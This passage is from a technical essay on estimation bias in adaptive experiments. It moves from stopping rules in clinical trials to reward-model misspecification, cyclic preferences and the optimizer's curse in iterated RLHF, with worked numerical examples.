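Group sequential trials are far more common. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, work through MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. The investigators planned to examine the results halfway and to stop if the test statistic, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, exceeded 2.797. At the end, 1.977 would be enough. (This is the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which demands stronger evidence at earlier looks.)

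At the interim look, 27 of 101 patients on the extract had relief, against 12 of 97 on placebo. The difference was 14.4 percentage points and the statistic was 2.540, so the trial continued. The final counts were 42 of 143 and 21 of 134, a difference of 13.7 points. The final statistic was 2.718, which exceeded the lower threshold.

Robertson and colleagues simulated this design 100,000 times for each of three values of the true benefit to see how the stopping rule affects the estimate. All figures except the share of trials are in percentage points.

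| True benefit | Share of trials that stop early | Average estimate if stopped | Average estimate if continued | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 18.8 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 37% | 19.7 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| 18 | 65% | 21.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

When the true benefit is 10 points, the average estimate is nearly 20 points among the trials that stop early, but only 10.3 points over all trials. Statisticians call the average error among trials that ended in a particular way *conditional bias*, and the average error over all trials *unconditional bias*.

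The unconditional bias is small here because the interim look came late. At that look, the estimate is unbiased over all trials, so the overestimates in trials about to stop balance the underestimates in trials about to continue. New data then dilute the error only in the trials that continue. These data supply 20.5% of the final information, so 20.5% of the overestimate is no longer balanced. Multiplying 0.205 by the 15% chance of stopping and the 8.8-point overestimate gives a bias of 0.27 points, which matches the table. An earlier look would leave a larger share of the overestimate unbalanced and also make the overestimate itself larger, because the interim estimate would rest on fewer patients.

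### The argument over trials that stopped early

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same effect in published trials. It compared relative risks in 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with those in 424 matching trials that had not, across 63 medical questions. A relative risk is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the relative risk in the other trials were 0.8, a 20% reduction, it would be about 0.57 in the stopped trials, a 43% reduction. The gap was largest for stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events. After accounting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with and without a formal stopping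 rule.

Several groups of statisticians objected in letters to the journal. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, compared the method to sorting patients into treatment and control groups after seeing who recovered. Trials stop early because their results are good, so their results are bound to look better than those of trials that didn't stop. Goodman, Berry and Wittes, who cited a 2009 paper by Freidlin and Korn, added that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results, and that it is negligible over all trials. They thought leaving the stopped trials out of a summary of the evidence would do more harm than including them.

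Freidlin and Korn also wrote in, with Mooney, to defend three cancer trials in the sample. They pointed out that in one case the stopped trials had tested a breast cancer drug after surgery, while two of the three comparison trials had tested it in patients whose cancer had spread. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate benefits, but called the bias modest and easy to correct, and said it was a poor reason to keep giving patients an inferior treatment.

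In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori reported a ratio of 0.75 for the cancer trials, close to the overall figure. When they compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio was 0.85. They also argued that real trials differ from idealised simulations, for instance because an apparent success can discourage later trials that might have contradicted it.

The MUSEC simulation supports the critics' main statistical point, that a ratio like 0.71 is a poor guide to the bias of the procedure. With a true benefit of 10 points, the estimates in stopped trials average 18.8, more than double the average in completed ones, yet the procedure as a whole is off by only 0.3 points. But someone with a single stopped trial has an estimate from the group that averages 18.8, and knowing that other trials erred in the opposite direction doesn't make that estimate more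 accurate. A developer who has just stopped collecting comparisons because the scores look good is in the same position.

### Corrected estimates and their costs

Most corrections reduce bias but increase random error. Mean squared error is a common way to weigh the two. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance.

Data splitting is the simplest correction. Whenever the rule picks an arm, the experimenter draws from it twice, lets only the first result guide later choices, and estimates the arm's mean from the second results alone. The estimate is unbiased but uses only half of the data. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with 8 to 40 draws, splitting raised the mean squared error by 1% to 35%. The RLHF equivalent is to withhold some comparisons from every reward model used to train a policy. Bai and colleagues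 came close to this by fitting two reward models to separate halves of the data. However, if the held-out comparisons come from the same policy's answers, they contain as little information as the training comparisons about answers the policy has stopped writing.

The conditional maximum likelihood estimator of Nie and colleagues uses all the data but requires knowledge of the sampling rule. It finds the means that make the observed results most probable given the sequence of arms the rule picked, whereas ordinary maximum likelihood does not condition on that sequence. If a greedy rule abandoned an arm after two draws, those draws must have been poor, and the estimator adjusts for that. The calculation is unstable when the rule is strictly greedy, so the method adds random noise to the choice of arms. In the same simulations, between 2% and 18% of the original bias remained, and the mean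 squared error fell to between 40% and 99% of its original value.

Some of this gain probably comes from the noise. With the settings they used, a greedy rule choosing between arms with averages of 1.0 and 0.75 would pick the better arm only 56% of the time, so the data are spread much more evenly across the arms. Both methods also change how the data are collected, so neither helps with an existing dataset.

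Another approach, Rao–Blackwellisation, starts with an unbiased but wasteful estimate, such as an arm's first result, and averages it over every order of results that the rule could have produced with the same totals. In the three-draw example from the previous section, arm 1 might end with one yes and one no. If arm 2's only result was a no, arm 1's results could have come in either order, and the estimate is 0.5, the same as the plain average. If arm 2's only result was a yes, arm 1 must have started with a yes to receive a second draw, so only one order is possible and the estimate is 1.

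This estimator is unbiased, unlike the plain average. But when both true means are 0.5, its mean squared error is higher (0.188 versus 0.156) because it leaves out arm 1's second result whenever arm 2's first result is a yes. Bowden and Trippa derived an estimator of this kind in 2017 for response-adaptive trials with yes/no outcomes. Robertson and colleagues say such estimators can have a large mean squared error and require a lot of computation.

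An estimator that is unbiased over all trials can still be biased among those that continued, and correcting one bias can make the other worse. For MUSEC, the plain estimate is 13.7 points. The best unconditionally unbiased estimator lowers it to 12.8, because the plain estimate tends to be too high when averaged over all trials. The best conditionally unbiased estimator raises it to 17.2, because a trial that continued must have had an interim result below the threshold. Robertson and colleagues slightly prefer conditional estimators but say that statisticians have reached no consensus. The conditional estimator is also much noisier. In their simulations with a true benefit of 14 points, its typical error (bias and random variation combined) in trials that continued was about 7.1 points, compared with about 4.7 for the plain estimate, even though the plain estimate was 2.7 points too low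 on average.

Shrinkage pulls surprising estimates towards a more plausible value, accepting some bias in return for less variance. Suppose a stopped trial reports a benefit of 18.8 points, while experience with similar drugs suggests about 5. If both figures are equally precise, the shrunk estimate is halfway between them, at 11.9. The result depends on the expectation chosen, and an optimistic one corrects very little. Pocock and Hughes, who proposed the method for stopped trials, said it "works best in the hands of prior specifiers who are realists by nature". In trials with several treatments, statisticians can instead shrink the estimate for the best-performing treatment towards the average of all the treatments. Robertson and colleagues report that shrinkage is sometimes the most effective way to reduce mean squared error in such trials. In trials that narrow down which patients to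 recruit, however, the shrunk estimate is often more biased than the uncorrected one.

When no formula for the bias exists, an analyst can simulate the whole trial many times, treating the estimated effects as the true ones, and subtract the average error of the simulated estimates from the original estimates. This bootstrap method suits complicated designs because it needs only a program that reproduces the trial's adaptation rule. For iterated RLHF, the program would have to retrain the reward model and the policy in every simulated run, which would take a great deal of compute.

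### What regulators ask for

In its November 2019 guidance on adaptive trials, quoted by Robertson and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration says sponsors should specify their statistical methods in advance, assess the bias of their estimates when they justify the design, and report adjusted estimates where suitable methods exist. The agency also warns that the bias extends to any outcome correlated with the one that guided the trial. By the same reasoning, a team that stops collecting data when helpfulness scores look good can't treat accuracy ratings from the same comparisons as an independent check, because the two are probably correlated.

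In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators agree on common standards, released E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trials, for consultation.

Robertson and colleagues advise investigators to simulate the candidate estimators over a range of plausible effects before the trial begins. Investigators should then name one adjusted estimate as primary and report it beside the unadjusted one, so that nobody can pick the most favourable estimate afterwards. Few trials disclose any correction for bias: 3 of 46 group sequential trials that had stopped early, 2 of 22 trials that dropped treatments along the way, and none of 17 that used response-adaptive randomisation.

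### What a reward-model team lacks

These corrections depend on conditions that trial investigators arrange in advance. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, formally state two of them. A rule fixed beforehand must determine the probability of each treatment from the trial's history, and that probability must never be zero. An RLHF team can record the probability of each answer under its policy, but not the probability that a manager will look at the results and order more comparisons in Hindi, as happened at Meta. A trained policy also gives many answers a probability so close to zero that they will never appear in the data.

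Most unbiased estimators likewise need decision rules fixed in advance. Median-unbiased estimators, whose estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, allow some unplanned changes. Statisticians have developed them mainly for trials with a few distinct stages and a formal test that combines the stages' results.

A trial also measures the same outcome in the same way throughout, whereas in iterated RLHF the raters, their instructions and the prompts can all change between rounds. Li and Zhao show by simulation that standard methods can be biased when the people in an experiment change over time. Their method avoids this bias by using the recorded probabilities to estimate effects only for the people who took part.

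The number of arms is the hardest difference to remove. A trial compares a handful of treatments, each given to dozens or hundreds of patients, and every correction above adjusts each treatment's average. A policy can write a practically unlimited number of answers, and raters see most of them once or never. An answer's score therefore depends mainly on comparisons of other answers, because the reward model uses the same parameters to score them all.

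## Why the effect depends on whether the reward model can represent the true preferences

Sharing parameters across answers can help as well as harm. When a policy stops writing a certain kind of answer, comparisons of other answers still carry some information about its score. They lead to the right score only if some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true preferences. In that case, comparisons of every kind favour that setting, and it matters less how the system chose them. Otherwise, the fit is a compromise that depends on the mix of comparisons.

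### Why the sampling rule drops out of the likelihood

Suppose that one setting of the parameters, θ, is exactly right. In each round of data collection, a prompt x arrives, the system picks two answers, and a rater chooses between them. Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas (2025), in *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification*, split the probability of a round's data in a bandit experiment into three matching factors. For comparisons, the product is

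p(x) × π(pair | x, history) × P(choice | x, pair; θ)

The middle factor is the propensity. It can change every round in response to earlier results, but given those results, it does not depend on θ. The log-likelihood of the whole dataset is the sum of the logarithms of all these factors, so the propensities add only a constant. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is therefore the same as if the list of pairs had been fixed in advance. A decision to stop also adds only a constant, provided that it depends only on recorded results.

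The argument fails if selection depends on the rater's choice in the comparison itself. Suppose a developer deletes comparisons in which the rater picked the shorter answer, because those choices look like mistakes. Longer answers then win more often in the remaining data than the true θ predicts, so the fit is wrong no matter how many comparisons remain.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that statistical analyses often assume the choice of items to compare is independent of their strengths. Iterated RLHF breaks this assumption, so theorems that rely on it don't automatically apply, but the likelihood is still correct.

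An estimate can be biased even when the likelihood is right. The plain averages in the three-draw example are maximum-likelihood estimates, and the greedy rule still biases them downwards.

Consistency is easier to obtain. Suppose the only unknown is the difference d between two answers' scores, and let y be 1 if the rater picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. Each comparison adds y − σ(d) to the slope of the log-likelihood, where σ is the logistic function. At the true d, this term has mean zero given everything that came before, so the terms tend to cancel when summed. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the information collected, while the curvature that keeps the estimate near the truth grows in proportion to the information. The error therefore shrinks as information accumulates, even if past results determine when this pair is compared.

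For a reward model that is linear in its features, Liu and colleagues give the information in one comparison as p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in features (a matrix, if there are several), where p is the chance that the rater picks the first answer. An evenly matched pair has p(1 − p) = 0.25, while a pair that splits 99 to 1 has about 0.01, so it takes about 25 of the lopsided pairs to replace one even pair. Two answers that both use bullet points have a difference of zero in that feature, which is why comparing lists with lists couldn't reveal the mistake in the earlier example.

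The greedy system in the earlier example with sources fails for the same reason, because information about the neglected version stops growing. Adaptive choice does lasting damage to a correctly specified model when it cuts off information in this way. (Even where information keeps growing, ordinary confidence intervals can still fail.)

### The Bayesian view and the frequentist reply

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses beliefs before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. The propensities are the same for every θ, so they cancel, and the posterior is the same as if the pairs had been fixed in advance. On this view, adaptive sampling and early stopping need no correction.

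In the three-draw example, suppose the prior treats every true mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior mean for an arm is then (yeses + 1) / (draws + 2), so an arm that the greedy rule abandons after a single no gets an estimate of 1/3. If we ran the experiment many times, drawing new true means from the prior each time, the average true mean of the arms abandoned after a single no would also be 1/3.

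A frequentist replies that a developer faces one set of true preferences and wants a method that works for those. With both true means fixed at 0.5, the posterior mean for arm 1 averages 0.49. With both at 0.9 it averages 0.69, and with both at 0.1 it averages 0.31. Most of the error in the last two cases comes from the prior, which strongly influences the estimate when an arm has only one or two draws. The errors cancel when we average over the prior, but that doesn't help a developer whose true means are both 0.9.

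More data would reduce the prior's influence, but adaptive sampling leaves some arms with very little data, so the prior matters most for those arms. Nobody has a carefully considered prior for a reward model with billions of parameters. The Bayesian argument is valid, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the prior and likelihood are, and a misspecified reward model has the wrong likelihood.

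### A consistency theorem for adaptively chosen pairs

*Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimates can converge when earlier results determine which pairs are compared. Each pair consists of two language models from a fixed list, rather than two individual answers. A vector X describes each prompt, each language model i has its own coefficient vector θᵢ, and the model's score on the prompt is the dot product X·θᵢ. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to these scores.

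Their algorithm first mixes exploration and exploitation. In round t, it picks a random pair with probability 1/t^α. Otherwise, it compares the language model with the highest estimated score for the current prompt with a random opponent. With α = 1/4, the value in their simulations, it picks a random pair in about 70 of the first 200 rounds. After a set number of rounds, it always picks the model with the highest estimated score, still with a random opponent.

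While the algorithm explores, the estimation error is at most of order t^(α − 1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound requires that the prompts vary in every direction, so that they reveal every coefficient, and that enough of the possible pairs can be compared. With α = 1/4, halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, while independent samples would require only four times as many.

The later stage recovers the usual rate, an error of order 1/√t, but only under further conditions. The exploring stage must last long enough, and the language models' coefficients must not be too far apart. Each language model must be the best choice for a reasonable share of prompts, which must be varied. The best choice then changes from prompt to prompt, so data on every language model keep arriving without deliberate exploration. Near-ties for the best score must also be rare, in the sense that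 the chance of the best score exceeding the next by less than δ is at most proportional to δ.

In simulations, an algorithm estimated the coefficients poorly when it always picked the language model it rated highest. An algorithm that kept exploring throughout had the smallest estimation error but chose worse language models along the way. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked five language models on 100 anatomy questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

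The theorem shows that adaptively chosen comparisons can yield consistent estimates, but its conditions are hard to meet in iterated RLHF. Training makes the policy less likely to write answers that aren't the best for any prompt, so data on those answers become scarcer. Late in training, many of the remaining answers are nearly tied. The theorem also assumes that scores are linear in known features, so it doesn't apply to a reward model of the wrong form.

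### A reward model that can only reward length

Suppose answers to a prompt have zero, one or two paragraphs of explanation. Raters like one paragraph best, and the true scores for lengths 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model's score can only be a constant times length, so its only parameter is the slope.

If all comparisons are between lengths 0 and 1, raters pick the longer answer 73% of the time, and the fitted slope is +1. If all are between lengths 1 and 2, they pick the longer answer 27% of the time, and the fitted slope is −1. The answers in every pair differ in length by 1, so the model predicts the same probability that the longer answer wins for both kinds of pair. Fitting it to a mixture therefore gives the slope that matches the longer answer's overall share of wins.

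| Comparisons of lengths 0 and 1 | Comparisons of lengths 1 and 2 | Wins for the longer answer | Fitted slope | Length with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 73% | +1 | 2 |
| 75% | 25% | 62% | +0.47 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | none |
| 25% | 75% | 38% | −0.47 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 27% | −1 | 0 |

The true optimum, length 1, never gets the highest score. The model in the first row fits the pairs it was trained on perfectly, but it predicts that 73% of raters would prefer length 2 to length 1, when only 27% would. Its expected cross-entropy loss on comparisons of lengths 1 and 2 is 1.04, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. Collecting more comparisons of lengths 0 and 1 reduces the standard error of the slope, from about 0.23 with 100 comparisons to about 0.02 with 10,000, but the slope still gives the wrong prediction for length 2.

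Suppose a policy trains against the first fit and moves to lengths 1 and 2, where the developer collects an equal number of new comparisons. Pooling the two batches gives a slope of 0, which gives the policy no guidance. Keeping only the latest batch gives −1, which sends the policy back towards length 0, where the next batch would give +1 again. A developer who retrained often and moved the policy in small steps could still do well, because each slope points in the right direction from where the policy is. The policy would stay near length 1, although the reward model would never represent the true preferences.

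Leiner and colleagues give a similar example with numerical outcomes. The average outcome is 6a², where a is a dose between 0 and 1, and the analyst fits a straight line. Under a policy that uses doses from 0 to 0.5, the best line has a slope of 3, and under one that uses doses from 0.6 to 1, the slope is 9.6. (Their figure shows slopes of 4 and 15, which don't follow from the formula.) An analyst who fits a multiple of a² gets a coefficient of 6 under both policies.

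A correct model's best parameters are best for each kind of observation separately, so they are also best for any mixture. If the model is wrong, no parameters are best for every kind of observation, and the best fit is defined only relative to a chosen distribution. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) proves its results only for correct models and leaves the choice of distribution to future work. Leiner and colleagues solve this problem by fixing an evaluation policy, separate from the policies that collected the data, to serve as the target population.

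### The inconsistency argument for standard RLHF

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this reasoning to RLHF with a reward model fitted once, to the starting policy's answers. With more comparisons, the fitted parameters approach what they call θ°, the best approximation of human preferences on pairs that the starting policy writes. But later updates use the reward model to score the current policy's answers, and the best parameters for that are θ*, the best approximation on pairs the current policy would write.

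By definition, θ* has a loss no higher than that of θ° on the current policy's pairs. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no parameter setting reproduces human preferences, so θ° and θ* generally differ once the policy has changed. With unlimited data, the estimate converges to θ°, so it is an inconsistent estimator of θ*. The reward parameters determine the direction of each policy update, so the updates are generally inconsistent too, and the policy may not reach the optimum even with unlimited comparisons and training. In the length example, θ° is +1, and θ* is −1 once the policy's outputs have lengths 1 and 2.

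The paper's abstract attributes the inconsistency to the shift in the policy's answers, but a shift alone isn't enough to cause it. If some parameter setting is exactly right, it has the lowest possible loss on every distribution of pairs, so θ° and θ* give the same scores wherever the starting policy's data determine them. Unlimited data would determine the scores everywhere, because a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero. With a realistic number of comparisons, many answers never appear, and even a correctly specified reward model can score them wrongly. Overoptimisation in a real system is therefore weak evidence of misspecification, since too little data on the new answers could also cause it.

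A consistent estimate of θ* wouldn't guarantee a good policy either, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that fully maximised a reward with a slope of −1 would write answers of length 0, which are no better than answers of length 2. The estimate is useful for a small update to the policy, after which a new estimate is needed.

Iterated RLHF supplies new estimates by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues mention this option but consider it slow and expensive, and propose reweighting the old comparisons instead. A reward model fitted only to the latest batch estimates the right θ* for the start of the next training round, but the right θ* shifts as the policy changes during the round. A model fitted to pooled batches estimates the best compromise over several past policies, which may not suit the current one.

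### When a single score can't express the preferences

A more flexible reward model does not always solve the problem. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) consider a reward model that can give every answer any score and is trained on unlimited data. If the true preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting scores still depend on the policy that wrote the answers. Munos and colleagues prove that for any such policy, some other policy that writes the same answers in different proportions leads to different fitted scores.

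The proof starts from the fact that, for each answer the policy writes, the fitted scores predict the correct average win rate against the policy's own answers. The scores can get individual pairs wrong as long as the errors cancel in that average. If the policy changes how often it writes each answer, the errors stop cancelling, and the scores have to change.

Munos and colleagues show that a cycle of preferences like the one described earlier can arise even when each person is consistent. In their example, one person ranks three answers, from best to worst, as C, A, B, another as B, C, A, and a third as A, B, C. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

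If a policy writes the three answers equally often, each has an average win rate of one half, and the fitted scores are equal. If it instead writes B almost all the time, nearly every informative comparison involves B. A beats B two times in three, so A's score is ln 2 higher than B's, and C loses to B two times in three, so C's score is ln 2 lower. The gap between A and C is 2 ln 2, and the reward model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, but only 33% do. A policy trained on these scores moves to A. Comparisons centred on A then make C look best, and comparisons centred on C make B look best, so repeated retraining could move the policy from B to A to C and back to B.

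One solution is a model that takes two answers as input and predicts which one people prefer, without giving either a score. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences, and with enough data on every pair, its predictions don't depend on how often the policy writes each answer. It still has to extrapolate to pairs that nobody has compared.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average mismatch between the true and predicted preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. They measure mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. If the model can represent the true preferences, the best fit has no mismatch on any pair in the data, so the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the best fit matches common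 pairs closely but leaves large errors on rare ones. In either case, pairs that never appear in the data don't affect the fit.

The test used 16 artificial items with known true preferences. One set of preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The other was altered so that no scores could reproduce it, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. The error in the table is the average gap between predicted and true preference probabilities, in percentage points.

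| Comparisons | Error, Bradley–Terry preferences | Error, altered preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The fitted scores approached the same best-fitting scores in both cases, and about equally fast. A developer who checked only whether the scores had settled would see no difference between the two cases, even though predictions were more than twice as far from the truth with the altered preferences.

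The best-fitting scores can reverse the average direction of a preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, two of which have a trait. In comparisons between an answer with the trait and one without, the true log-odds favour the trait on average. The policy writes the four answers with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Even with unlimited comparisons drawn this way, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are lower on average for the answers with the trait. The example was deliberately constructed, so it doesn't suggest that such reversals are common.

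### How far large networks escape the problem

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) study models that learn from one distribution of inputs and make predictions on another. They prove that if the model is well specified, ordinary maximum likelihood on the original data is the best possible method, up to a constant factor. This no longer holds if the model is misspecified. They argue that modern networks are expressive enough to be "approximately" well specified.

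Even when the reward model can represent the true preferences, a mismatch between the distributions can increase its error. The error bound of Ge and colleagues is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of observations, I_S is the information in one observation from the original distribution, and I_T is the information in one from the new distribution. With a single parameter, this is I_T/I_S divided by n, so if an old comparison carries a hundredth of the information that a new one would, it takes a hundred times as many old comparisons to reach the same bound. The theorem assumes independent observations, so it doesn't directly cover data from a policy that keeps changing in response to its own results.

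In the length example, a reward model that can also use the square of length can reproduce the true scores exactly, with 2 × length − length². But comparisons of lengths 0 and 1 determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 1, so the score for length 2 remains undetermined. A common way to settle such cases is to penalize large coefficients slightly, which here makes both 0.5. The fitted model then predicts that 88% of raters prefer length 2 to length 1, which is further from the true share than the simpler model's prediction of 73%.

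Once the developer adds comparisons of lengths 1 and 2, the flexible model can fit both batches, in any proportions, while the rigid model fits the old batch less well as it fits the new one. If predictions for first-round pairs get worse after retraining on pooled data, even with plenty of comparisons from both rounds, the model may be too rigid, though incomplete training could have the same effect.

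Evidence from large reward models is harder to interpret. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that reward models pick up surface cues that predict people's choices in the training data. To reduce the reliance on those cues, it estimates how extra weight on each training pair would change the model's errors on a benchmark, then retrains with new weights. The mix of pairs matters, as we would expect if the model is misspecified, but a flexible model with too little data would also respond to new weights.

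Pukdee and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained a separate scoring layer on its internal features for each of four public datasets, using 10,000 comparisons from each. On a test set drawn from one of the four, UltraFeedback, the layer trained on UltraFeedback comparisons was right 82% of the time, while the others scored between 74% and 78%. The two weakest were trained on datasets that emphasise safety, whereas the test covered general instructions. The gap shows that the source of the comparisons still matters even with a large network's features. It can't be attributed to misspecification alone, because the datasets also differ in who made the choices and on what grounds.

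A larger network can remove errors that come from too few features or parameters, but it can't represent cyclic preferences as long as it outputs one score per answer and training uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Fang and colleagues note that sixteen answers to one prompt have 120 pairwise preference probabilities, while Bradley–Terry scores have only 15 free values to match them. It is unclear how badly real preferences violate the formula. Pukdee and colleagues derive a condition that would reveal violations, but they expect it to be hard to test on data as complex as text.

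Experiments with a gold reward model can't settle the matter, because their design fixes both kinds of misspecification in advance. Wolf and colleagues use reward models far smaller than the gold model they imitate, so limited capacity probably causes larger errors than it would in a bigger reward model. The gold model also ranks all answers by a single score, so its preferences are never cyclic, whereas those of a group of real raters might be.

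## How optimising the scores makes the chosen answers look better than they are

Even if a reward model has exactly the right form and learned from an ordinary random sample of comparisons, its scores can be too high for the answers a policy ends up writing. Training shifts the policy towards high-scoring answers, and some of these score highly partly by luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) makes the general argument for business decisions. If a manager picks the project with the highest estimated value, that project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Adaptive choosing biased the reported bandit averages upwards for the same reason.

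If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. When the true values differ, errors decide the choice less often and the overestimate shrinks. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original simulation had given 0.22 instead of 0.54. Near-ties between a policy's answers late in training most closely resemble the case with equal true values.

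### Choosing one answer out of sixteen

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. Their true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score for each answer is its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Every score is unbiased, because an answer's average score over many refits on fresh data would equal its quality.

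Quality and error each have a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the top score averages 1.41 × 1.77, or 2.50. Because quality and error vary equally, on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The top-scored answer has an expected quality of 1.25, so its score is too high by 1.25 on average.

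Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general result, which for independent errors comes to

expected overestimate = κₙ σₑ² / √(σ_q² + σₑ²)

Here σ_q and σₑ are the standard deviations of quality and error, and κₙ is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. With the same standard deviations as before, the overestimate is 0.73 for 4 answers and 2.29 for 1,000. Choosing from more answers is still worthwhile, because it raises the expected quality by the same amounts, but the score rises twice as much as the quality does.

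Hu and Tang also allow for an error that all the candidates share. If all 16 answers are bulleted lists and the reward model overrates lists, every score is too high by the same amount, which doesn't change which answer is chosen. The optimizer's curse comes from errors that differ between the answers.

Overestimating the chosen answer is a separate problem from choosing the wrong one. The best of the 16 answers has an average quality of 1.77, so choosing by noisy scores lowers average quality by 0.52. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, points out that researchers have defined the winner's curse in several ways. In this example, the winner's estimate exceeds its own true value by 1.25 and the true value of the best option by 0.73. Someone who only wants the best outcome needs neither figure, because only the choice affects what they get.

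Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, whose strength depends on prior beliefs about how much the options vary. Here that means halving every score, and the top answer's score then averages 1.25, as it should. Halving keeps the answers in the same order, so the policy would still choose the same one, but the order can change if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and another, similar to many answers that raters have compared, scores 1.6 with an error variance of 0.25. Their adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.28, so the second is probably better. An ordinary reward model outputs only the score, so a developer would need to get the error variances elsewhere.

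There is some evidence that so simple a model describes real reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a similar choice among independent normal values, made on the basis of pairwise comparisons. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies, which measures how far training has moved the policy. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit. Only more comparisons can, and they do so slowly.

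Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and used each fitted model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the result is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The theorem assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers' quality. They leave adaptive collection, and therefore iterated RLHF, to future work.

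### What a fresh label corrects

After the first round, the policy writes mostly the top-scored answer, and the developer collects a new label for it. Suppose for simplicity that each label measures quality directly, with the same error variance as the original score. The new label's error is unrelated to why the answer was chosen, so the label is unbiased and averages 1.25, the true average quality. If the developer averages it with the old score, the result is about 1.87, still 0.62 too high. Including a second new label would reduce the overestimate to 0.42, and a third would reduce it to 0.31.

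Discarding the old score would remove the bias entirely, but a single new label is noisy. Its mean squared error is 1, compared with about 0.80 for the average of the old score and the new label. A developer who keeps only the latest batch of comparisons therefore removes the old bias but loses some precision. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the new batch.

The answers that the policy abandons get no such correction. The lowest of the 16 scores averages −2.50, while the answer that receives it has an expected quality of −1.25. Psychologists and organisation theorists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, a term that *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) credits to Denrell and March. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, by Denrell, extends the argument from learners who completely avoid whatever they rate poorly to learners who only take smaller samples of it. A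 policy usually does the latter, since training makes low-scoring answers rarer without ruling them out.

An example with three answers can show this over two rounds of retraining. The example assumes that every new label happens to equal the answer's true quality and that the reward model averages all the labels an answer has received.

| Answer | True quality | Initial score | After first refit | After second refit |
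|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

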